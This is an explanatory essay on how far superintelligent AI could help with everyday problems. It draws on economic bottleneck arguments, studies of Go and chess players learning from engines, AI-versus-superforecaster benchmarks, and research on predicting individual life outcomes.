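# Can superintelligent systems help people with everyday problems, and what limits the help?

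## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A superintelligence is an AI system that reasons far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped establish this meaning in the late 1990s. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* counts "general wisdom and social skills" among the fields, along with scientific creativity. Social skills matter for everyday problems such as a rift between two sisters, where mathematical talent does little to help. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a primer from 2016, likewise warns against picturing such a system as brilliant with machines but hopeless with people. It might also be far more persuasive than any human.

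Most hopes for superintelligence concern science. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed that what he calls "powerful AI" could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten. An everyday problem is a recurring difficulty of ordinary life, such as a quarrel, an unfinished tax return or a poor choice of job. Scientific progress could help with some of these problems. A new drug for insomnia would help millions of bad sleepers, and Amodei expects discoveries of that sort to deal with many everyday psychological troubles. But those gains would come from laboratory research. The narrower question here is whether better thinking about people's own situations, with today's medicines, laws and incomes, would leave them better off.

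Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks this may be the larger benefit. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, an open letter of July 2025, he wrote that the most meaningful effect on people's lives would probably come from a personal system that helps them reach their goals and "be a better friend". A year later, *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026), published in Fortune, collected examples from his own home. His agent monitors his sleep, watches him train, plans weekend baking with his eight-year-old daughter and orders the ingredients. Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, asked what the AI was doing there that a loving father couldn't do or wouldn't want to. Her objection is mostly about what people should want to hand over, but it also raises a practical problem, since most parents who never bake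 with their children have recipes but lack a free afternoon.

Insight here means knowing what would solve a problem, as distinct from having the data, the will, the means or the agreement of others. A bottleneck is the factor that currently limits a result, so improving the other factors adds little. Fernando Borretti's *Human Bottlenecks* (2026) cites Liebig's law of the minimum, a farming rule that the scarcest nutrient limits a crop's growth. His own example is attention deficit disorder. To-do lists, calendars and timers made him "kind of functional" and then stopped helping, and medication brought the remaining improvement.

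Borretti also proposes a test, which is to consider one day at work and ask which specific actions an AI looking over one's shoulder could have taken that would have made a difference. It is a good test, but it is probably biased towards the answer "none", because people are bad at imagining advice they have never had. Borretti partly concedes this when he writes that someone without the relevant knowledge never thinks to ask the question.

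One expectation is that poor thinking causes most everyday problems, so much better thinking would transform daily life. The opposite expectation is that much better thinking would change daily life little, because improvement is mainly limited by motivation, money, time and other people.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei suggests making the disagreement more precise by treating intelligence as an economic input, like labour or land. Economists define the marginal returns to an input as the extra output from one more unit when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little if it has run out of planes. The marginal returns to intelligence are how much a result improves when the reasoning behind it gets better and nothing else changes. Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would remake the world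 in days (it "isn't magic fairy dust"), and he finds it equally implausible that it would add very little. The returns should vary by task, depending on what else is in short supply.

He lists five things that can limit the help, and each applies to everyday problems. The first is the speed of the outside world. A person who gets two migraines a month and wants to know whether giving up red wine helps has to wait most of a year to find out, however clever the adviser is. The second is the need for data. Nobody can work out why an old friend has gone quiet if the friend has told no one. The third is intrinsic complexity. Whether a job will still be pleasant in six years depends on a manager the firm hasn't hired yet and a reorganisation nobody has planned.

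Amodei's constraints from humans include laws, the behaviour of governments and people's willingness to change their habits. A family with a perfect design for a loft conversion still needs planning permission, and perhaps the neighbours' goodwill. *To What Extent Is Intelligence the Bottleneck?*, a newsletter essay that offers little evidence, suggests that a large bureaucracy given a superb planning system may use it to make better slides defending what it already intended to do. Physical laws are the last constraint. For example, a parent cannot attend a school play in Leeds and a meeting in London at the same time.

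Amodei argues that, over time, intelligence gets around many of these limits, for instance by building instruments to collect the missing data. Zuckerberg wants people to wear glasses that let the AI see and hear what they do, which would give it far more information than a typed paragraph. But the glasses would also bring a microphone into their homes, and Osmonbekov notes that Meta's privacy record makes it hard to persuade people to accept this.

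How fast do the returns fall off? The economist Benjamin Jones has worked out a version for research laboratories, and its logic should hold roughly for any job that consists of several tasks. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses three quantities: the share of tasks that machines can do (γ), how good machines are at those tasks, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another (θ, a negative number; the further below zero, the more the weakest task drags down the whole). If machines become 1% better at their tasks, progress speeds up by s%, where s is the share of the budget that goes to machines:

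s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − γ)/γ) × C^(θ/(θ−1)))

C is how many times more cost-effective machines are than people at the tasks they do. Because θ is negative, the exponent is positive, so s shrinks as C grows, which means each further improvement in the machines adds less.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. If machines do half the tasks and θ is −1, s is 0.5 when machines are as cost-effective as people and about 0.09 when they are a hundred times as cost-effective. In the second case, the whole project runs about 3.3 times as fast as people alone could manage on the same budget. Infinitely good machines would raise this only to 4 times, because people still do the other half of the tasks. If machines do 90% of the tasks, still at a hundred times the human level, the project runs almost 28 times as fast. For everyday help, this suggests that an assistant that also books the appointment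 and fills in the form may be more useful than one that gives slightly wiser advice about whether to go.

People who accept the framework still disagree about how it applies to daily life. The economist Tyler Cowen, replying to Amodei in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), expected slower progress because he thinks human imperfections, institutions and laws will limit it more than Amodei thinks they will. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further. In remarks that Asia Times quoted, he conjectured that intelligence has an optimum, so increasing it is more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller.

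The usual reply, given in *Superintelligence FAQ*, is that lions are bigger and stronger than people, yet people keep lions in zoos. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), answer that human bodies and brains have barely changed since prehistory, and that the power people have gained since then comes from knowledge and tools. A simpler reason not to rely on the lion example here is that an adviser gets nothing done unless somebody takes the advice, whereas a zookeeper acts on the lion directly and doesn't need its cooperation.

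### Five conditions for advice to help

For advice to leave someone better off, five things all have to go right:

1. The answer is findable from the information available.
2. It reaches the person, who has to ask, describe the situation well enough, and understand and believe the reply.
3. The person acts on it.
4. Acting on it improves the outcome.
5. Other people's responses do not cancel the gain.

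The last is easy to forget. An AI system that writes excellent cover letters helps an applicant if nobody else applying for the job has it, but if all two hundred applicants have it, still only one of them can get the job.

*Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine* gives a similar list for medicine, describing the path from research to healthier patients as a "leaky pipe" with seven steps. Among other things, the clinician has to know of the research, accept it and remember to use it, and the patient has to agree to the treatment. If each step lost 10% of the cases that reached it, fewer than half would get through all seven.

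The same arithmetic applies to everyday advice. Suppose that people who sleep badly consult an AI system, and take some invented figures, each of them the chance that a condition holds once the earlier ones have held. The system finds the right answer with chance 0.7. The answer gets through to the person with chance 0.5, the person acts on it with chance 0.5, and acting on it works with chance 0.6. Nobody else loses when one person sleeps well, so the fifth condition is certain. Advice then helps in

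0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.105,

or 10.5% of cases. Replace the system with one that always finds the right answer and change nothing else, and the figure rises to 15%. Leave the answers as flawed as they were but get every one of them across, and it reaches 21%.

This result supports the sceptics only if a better adviser changes nothing else. Such an adviser might also ask about a detail the person forgot to mention, explain its advice more clearly, or choose a remedy the person will stick with over the one that is best in theory. If it always found the answer and also raised the next three chances to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, advice would help in about 34% of cases, more than three times the original rate. The dispute is therefore over whether a smarter adviser would change those later chances, and by how much, which arithmetic can't settle.

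### Signs that insight is the bottleneck

Amodei faces a similar problem in biology, where he looks at past discoveries to judge whether cleverness or something else limits progress. The same few researchers often make the big discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. And successful projects are often small and cheap, so money probably wasn't the limit.

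The most direct evidence that better advice would help with an everyday problem is that people who get correct advice do better than people who don't. If they do no better, lack of knowledge wasn't what held them back. Another sign is that people who can buy expert advice avoid the problem. Wealthy people with good accountants seldom miss a tax deduction, but good therapists don't always keep them from divorcing. This evidence is weaker because money also buys other things that help, such as time, quiet and childcare.

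Another sign is that the best known remedy is already in use and still fails. Someone who still has back pain after following the standard treatment exactly may need an idea that nobody has had yet, but someone who never did the exercises probably doesn't. Even when the treatment was followed, its failure is ambiguous, because some failures come from bad luck that no reasoner could have foreseen.

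These signs point to two different shortages. When advice that experts already have changes outcomes, the person lacked insight that others had, and a cheap, merely competent system could provide it. A system cleverer than any living expert has a clear opportunity to help only where the best remedy fails even when applied carefully. Enthusiasts and sceptics both tend to confuse the two shortages.

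### How to read a trial

Asking people whether an AI system helped them is a poor way to find out. People who seek advice about saving may already be thrifty, and people who feel bad enough to ask about their sleep often improve on their own. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people by chance either to use the AI adviser or to join a control group, which shows what would have happened without it. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the adviser. In a small trial, chance alone can still produce a difference, so careful researchers report a range of plausible effects around their estimate.

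Trials measure different things, from exam marks to profits, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, which describe how widely individuals typically spread around their average. If test scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is two points. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. An effect of 0.5 would move the same person to about the 69th percentile, and a full standard deviation to about the 84th. The same two points are a larger effect in standard deviations when the group's scores are less spread out to begin with.

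A trial's result also depends on whom the researchers counted. Most trials compare everyone who was offered the adviser, including people who ignored it, with everyone who was not. If advice improves outcomes by 0.4 standard deviations among those who follow it, and a quarter follow it, the trial will show an improvement of 0.1. That figure measures the effect of offering help, but it is a poor measure of how good the advice was. What the control group had matters just as much, because an AI system may look far more useful when compared with no help than with a search engine.

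A trial can miss the fifth condition. If a hundred coached job seekers take jobs that a hundred others would otherwise have had, the coached group does better but total employment doesn't change. Each trial also tests one system at one date, so its result should be reported with both.

The most useful trials for this question also record what the system answered, what the person took from it, and what the person then did. These records can show at which step the help was lost. Each of the nine cases below ends with the condition that failed.

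## Go and chess: learning from machines that play better than anyone

Chess and Go players have had superhuman advisers for longer than almost anyone else. Chess programs for home computers caught up with the world's best players in the early 2000s and then surpassed them. In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Programs didn't reach the top level in Go until March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Within a year, a superhuman Go program called Leela was available to the public.

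Elo ratings measure players' strength, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, put the chess program Stockfish at 3,641 and Magnus Carlsen's peak at 2,882, so Carlsen could expect to win about 12 games in 1,000 against it. No human Go player has passed 3,900, while a successor to AlphaGo reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Ke Jie, the world's top player when AlphaGo beat him in 2017, concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

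### How players study with an engine

Players call such a program an engine. After a game, a player loads the moves into the engine, which estimates the player's chance of winning before and after each one. If the chance drops from 60% to 40% on move 23, the player goes back to that position, looks at the move the engine rates highest and plays through the line that would probably have followed. The player can also try another move and see the best reply. The engine's output doesn't include reasons, so the player still has to work out why the move was bad.

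Professional Go players used to replay their games together and argue about where things went wrong. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) quotes Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player of 2020, as saying that engines had made these discussions "almost meaningless".

This fast feedback removes an obstacle to learning. The result of a game comes hours after the early moves and doesn't show which moves were bad, so someone who plays sixty good moves and one terrible one learns only that they lost. An engine grades each move and shows what the alternative would have led to. Professional Go players can't use engines during games, so any improvement in their tournament moves has to come from what they learned beforehand.

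### Better moves after 2016

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, drawn from the first 60 moves of games played from 1950 to 2021. They had KataGo, a superhuman engine, choose its own move in every position, and compared the chance of winning after its move and after the human's. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the human's gave 52%, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

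Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from every earlier game on record. The earlier that move came, the more novel they considered the game. Because the records keep growing, the first new move should come later in the game each year, and before 2016 it did. Then it started to come earlier. They chart this change year by year but give no single figure for it.

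Move quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo. Moves that broke with precedent improved by about 1.1 percentage points, and other moves by about 0.6. Before 2016, the precedent-breaking moves had been about 0.6 points worse than the rest, so most of that gap closed.

Memorising the engine's moves probably accounts for some of the players' improvement, but it can't account for all of it. The quality of the 60% of human moves that differed from the engine's also rose. So did the quality of moves 21 to 50, by which time 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before.

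Choi and colleagues studied the first thirty moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards, that loss shrank by 0.756 points, or nearly a third. Each player makes fifteen of the thirty moves, so the improvement adds up to about 11 points by the end of the opening. Mistakes that lost ten points or more also fell by about a third.

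Everyone gained access to engines at about the same time, so neither study has a clean control group. Two other findings make it more likely that the engines caused the improvement. Players did not improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program much weaker than professionals, which suggests that extra practice against a computer wasn't enough. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) also describes an earlier natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did.

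### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Players who study with an engine ordinarily have to spot the patterns themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract the patterns first and then teach them. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, and it represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it considered and rejected. They searched for weighted sums of those numbers that stayed higher along the chosen line than along the rejected one, and treated each set of weights as a candidate concept.

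To find concepts that could be taught, the researchers kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero did not yet know but could learn from examples and apply to new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27% of the remainder because those concepts did not look distinctive enough compared with human games.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words. Three players went from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 correct answers out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47% after.

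In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a kind of trade most chess teaching warns against, and still have the better position.

The gains are encouraging, but the study had only four players and no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also concede that the lesson may have partly primed the players to look for strange moves. Even after the lesson, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the answers.

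There may be a limit to how much of an engine's skill anyone can teach. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a grandmaster-level chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. The network's early stages of calculation encode human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper stages, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy drops to 50–65%.

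### Who gains most

Choi and colleagues found that Go professionals under about 27 gained more than older ones, probably because younger players adopted engines more readily. Weaker professionals also gained somewhat more than the strongest, which narrowed the gap between them.

The evidence on amateurs is less encouraging. Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 people on Lichess, a free chess site, over up to 50 practice games each against computer opponents. Players asked for an engine review after 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses, although they could usually learn more from a loss. Reviewing losses was associated with better play later, and reviewing wins with slightly worse play. Both effects vanished once the researchers corrected for motivation, which suggests that keen players would have improved anyway. Stronger players were more willing to review their losses and seemed to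 get more from each review, so the skill gap widened.

The finding of no effect is less certain than the pattern of use. The correction relies partly on whether a player had already discovered the review feature, and keen players presumably discover it sooner. Fifty games also took an average of only 53 days, which is a short time to get better at chess. But many people plausibly do replay their wins because it's pleasant. Professionals study their mistakes as part of their job, which may be why weaker professionals catch up in Go while weaker amateurs fall behind in chess.

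An adviser can also help without being smarter than the learner. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) found that early chess computers improved people's play by substituting for scarce human opponents. But the computers didn't make typical human mistakes, so people who trained with them didn't learn to exploit those mistakes.

Better engines seem to have helped top chess players little. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from the games of leading players between 1985 and 2021. The quality of play mostly rose steadily, with a jump among the best juniors in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet spread. The very best players made no significant gain from the neural-network engines of the late 2010s. By then, chess players had been studying with superhuman engines for about a decade, whereas Go players went from having no useful engine to having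 a superhuman one. This difference is consistent with diminishing marginal returns to intelligence. However, the chess study excluded the first ten moves of every game as well-known theory, and Go players gained most in the opening, so the study may have missed part of the benefit.

### Why the human partner stopped helping

For some years after computers overtook people at chess, a person working with an engine could still beat an engine alone. *AI in Chess* (2026), a web survey, quotes former world champion Garry Kasparov on a 2005 tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. In his view, a weak player with a machine and a good process beat a strong computer by itself. The human partners steered the game towards openings that suited their engine, compared the suggestions of several engines and watched for known weaknesses.

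A human partner makes an engine stronger only by overruling it and being right more often than wrong. Good players could do this while engines had weaknesses they could recognise. As engines improved, those weaknesses became rarer and harder to spot. If the engine is right in 99 of 100 disagreements and the partner can't tell which one is the exception, the partner's best policy is always to defer, which adds nothing to the engine's play.

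In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in ordinary, mixed and engine-only tournaments and concluded that AI makes traditional human skills obsolete. Correspondence chess, which allows engines and gives players days for each move, now almost always ends in a draw. A contributor to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no wins in the world championship that began in 2022, and 136 draws and one win in a 2024 qualifying event. If human judgement still added much, the better human partner should sometimes beat the worse one, though draws alone don't prove that people contribute nothing, since two perfect teams would also draw.

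Chess players can improve while falling further behind machines. The best commercial engine reached Carlsen's level around 2006, and Stockfish is now rated roughly 760 points above him, even though elite players' moves became more accurate for much of that time. The gap doesn't hurt someone who wants to play better chess, but it matters more in jobs where the rules let the machine make the decision itself, because the person may no longer have a useful role.

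### How far the games resemble everyday problems

Go and chess are unusually well suited to machine advice. The rules never change and both players see the whole board, so an engine can test thousands of continuations before it recommends a move. An AI system helping someone apologize to their sister can't test thousands of apologies on her, and she may be hiding what upset her. Feedback is also much worse outside the games. A person who takes a job on an AI system's advice may need two years to find out whether it was a mistake, and will never see how the job they turned down would have gone.

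Repetition probably also matters. Choi and colleagues attribute the large gains in the opening to uncertainty, since players can't calculate far ahead on a nearly empty board. But openings also recur. A player may use a lesson about move eight again next week but will never again see the same position at move 90. If repetition does matter, studying with an AI system should help more with a recurring problem, such as a weekly argument about housework, than with a one-time decision, such as whether to emigrate.

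In one respect, an adviser could do more than Go and chess suggest. A Go professional has to learn from the machine and then play alone, but someone writing a difficult letter to a landlord can keep the AI system open throughout and only needs to follow its advice, whether or not they learn from it.

For professionals, the games satisfy the first four of the five conditions. An engine can find the answer from the board, its numbers convey the answer to players (less reliably for AlphaZero's deepest ideas), the players act on it, and their moves improve. Many amateurs don't meet the third condition because they avoid looking at their losses. The fifth condition is met if the goal is to play well, but not if it is to win, because one player's win is another's loss. After the engines arrived, younger Go professionals' winning rate against older ones rose from 53.1% to 58.5%, and the older players'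 rate fell by the same amount.

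## Forecasts of events and of people's lives

Choosing a house, a job or a spouse involves predicting how the choice will turn out. Ordinary life lacks the fixed rules that let a chess engine look ahead, so even an adviser that reasons extremely well may not be able to predict very far ahead. Its usefulness therefore depends partly on how much prediction can improve.

### The floor under a forecast

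Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened. An event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and right scores 0.

Suppose the sale of a flat has a 70% chance of going through by the end of June. A forecast f then scores, on average,

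0.7 × (1 − f)² + 0.3 × f² = 0.21 + (f − 0.7)².

The last term is zero when f is 0.7, so the best possible forecast scores 0.21 on average. That 0.21 is irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that no reasoner could predict from the data available. A decent estate agent who says 60% scores 0.22 on average, so a superintelligence with the same facts can improve the score by only 0.01.

New data can lower the floor. Suppose half the buyers already have a mortgage offer. Their sales go through 95% of the time and the others 45%, which averages to 70%. A forecaster who knows whether the buyer has an offer scores about 0.148 on average. Calling the buyer's broker to find out would therefore improve the score by about six times as much as the superintelligence did.

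### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, where computers far outperform people. They bet that in some fields people's error is already close to the lowest possible. Their leading example is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at this, particularly people working in teams with simple software, because most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events.

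Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disagrees with the pair on most things but admits he has never found a decisive refutation of this prediction. In his July 2026 post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he called it a great test case that a year or two of further results should settle. His post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses older evidence for the pair's view. In 2010, prediction markets, where people bet on events, had typical errors only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports and 6% smaller for films, which may mean there was little left to find. Alexander still leaned about 70–30 towards there being room for better forecasts.

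The human benchmark for forecasting is superforecasters, people whose records place them among the most accurate forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified them after finding that most experts on world affairs predicted little better than chance.

### Parity on ForecastBench

Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench data, describes the design. Each round has 500 questions, half generated automatically from data series such as share prices and half taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round in July 2024. The AI systems answer later questions, so the institute adjusts everyone's score for question difficulty.

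AI systems have quickly closed the gap with human superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20, run in October 2025, had a Brier score of 0.102. Superforecasters scored 0.017 better, a lead equal to about a year's progress at the recent pace, and the researchers extrapolated to parity in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

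The best of them, Cassi's, splits a question into sub-questions and searches for current news. Several models then make forecasts, and another model evaluates their reasoning and produces a final forecast. xAI's 2025 entry was much simpler. It gave one model search tools, asked for eight forecasts and averaged them.

"Indistinguishable" means that the test did not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing equal accuracy. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for the other two companies ranged from 0.14 to 0.16, which makes a real human lead more plausible.

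The economist Tim Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Harford describes the superforecasters' score as much better than guesswork and much worse than omniscience, but how much worse depends on the scale. An index score of 68.9 is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097, which means superforecasters have removed about 60% of the penalty for always answering 50%. Neither scale shows the best score a forecaster could achieve, because nobody knows the true chances of one-off events.

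### Old scores and borrowed prices

Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the parity claim within days. Its post *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024 and come from people who mostly worked alone and seldom revised their answers, although teams that discuss and update their forecasts do better. The post also objects that the "market" questions, which are meant to test judgment, include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. In another Good Judgment post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster points out that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

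Its most damaging objection is that models can score well on market questions by copying. Each question comes with a recent betting price, which is already a good forecast. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated 0.994 with those prices. Dominus compared 527 entries with the price they had been shown. After correcting for the number of comparisons, 442 were reliably worse than the price and none was reliably better. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price, hardly better than coin-flipping, and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

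However, the superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% looked about right. The superforecasters and Cassi's system are the only entries that come close to beating the price, by 0.017 and 0.022 Brier points respectively. The copying objection is a good reason to doubt that most AI systems forecast independently, but it doesn't show that people forecast better than AI systems.

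Good Judgment summarises a separate Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. The system's written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters kept their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. Their forecast was better, but a single meeting is weak evidence of skill, and a forecast of 100% scores very badly when it's wrong.

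### Live contests in 2026

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer the same questions as AI systems during the same season. The spring 2026 contest had 99 shared questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, and their work was hidden from the bots. They competed against a team of the ten bots that had done best on other questions. Most leading bot makers who answered a survey were using GPT-5.4.

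For an event that happens, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. The bots averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports an average of −0.26 for that summer. If the Pros give 70% to something that then happens, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and −0.26 means 69.8%. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Four Pros still ranked above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did far worse than the team of ten.

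Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* replies that Metaculus Pros aren't certified superforecasters, and that the AI companies have ignored its invitation to a proper match. But the Pros were chosen for their forecasting records, and this time the humans could work as a team.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has narrowly survived, since no result yet shows machines clearly forecasting better than the best people. We would expect this if people were already near the lowest possible error, but also during the few months when steadily improving machines draw level with them. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Alexander is too ready to assume the trend will continue, and that he would give Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit if progress did stop.

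Agreement between people and machines doesn't show that both have reached the lowest possible error, because both can make the same mistakes. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one in that time.

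### What a cheap forecast is worth

A system would be useful even if it only matched superforecasters, because hardly anyone can consult one. Alexander asked a system made by the company FutureSearch for the chance that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It gave an answer of 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A competitor's system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Alexander estimated that a human team would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

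Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, changed his mind about AI forecasting for a similar reason (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). A year earlier he had thought that machines lacked the judgment people get from living. He now suspects that people often use judgment as a shortcut when the analysis would take too long. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and in half an hour it can do research that would take him a week. The gain comes more from diligence than from deeper insight, and it is possible only when somebody has published the facts.

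Betting on such forecasts can be profitable, but the profits soon disappear as other people respond. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat it, because his system had already taken the easiest profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

### Predicting a single life

Thousands of people report on elections and interest rates, but almost no one reports on a teenager's school marks or a couple's happiness, which are closer to what people want to know about their own futures.

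The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020 in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. It used data from an American study that followed children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers gave them the outcomes for half of the families and tested the predictions on families whose outcomes had been withheld. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries, many using the best machine-learning methods of the time.

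The organisers measured accuracy by R², which is 0 for a model that predicts the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be if the model predicted the average for every child. With 0.05, it is less than 3% smaller.

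The organisers also ran a simple regression with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her education, her marital status, and her race or ethnicity), and the fourth was the same outcome, or a similar one, measured at age nine. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this regression. The teams' models tended to fail on the same children, and the size of the error depended much more on the family than on the method.

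The result has at least two possible explanations besides lives being mostly luck, and both are gaps in the data that better reasoning could not fill. Four thousand families may be too few to learn subtle patterns from, in which case a larger study would help. Or the survey may not have asked about what mattered. Six years passed between the last data and the outcomes, long enough for a parent to fall ill or a good teacher to take an interest, and answers collected at age nine could not include those events.

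Couples are a useful comparison because researchers can ask them about the exact thing being predicted. Samantha Joel and colleagues pooled 43 studies of 11,196 couples for *Machine Learning Uncovers the Most Robust Self-Report Predictors of Relationship Quality*, also published in 2020. They used random forests, a method that averages many decision trees and can pick up complicated combinations of answers. People's views of the relationship, such as how committed they thought their partner was, explained up to 45% of the differences in satisfaction at the time, but at most 18% by the end of a study. Once the model had one person's account of the relationship, adding both people's personalities and the partner's answers did not improve its predictions.

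Joel and colleagues found that no combination of questionnaire answers could do much to predict whether a relationship would get better or worse. That's discouraging for anyone who wants an AI system to tell them whether to stay, since people in that position usually know how happy they are now and need to know whether that will change. But questionnaires are a crude record of a relationship. The lowest achievable prediction error would be different, and possibly much lower, for a system that had read ten years of the couple's messages, which Joel and colleagues couldn't test.

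Larger records help predict some outcomes. In 2024, Germans Savcisens and colleagues published *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*, which drew on Danish registers covering about six million people. They turned each life into a sequence of events, such as a new job, a change of address or a diagnosis, and trained a model on the sequences much as language models train on text. The model predicted with about 78% accuracy which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, in a sample balanced so that guessing would be right half the time.

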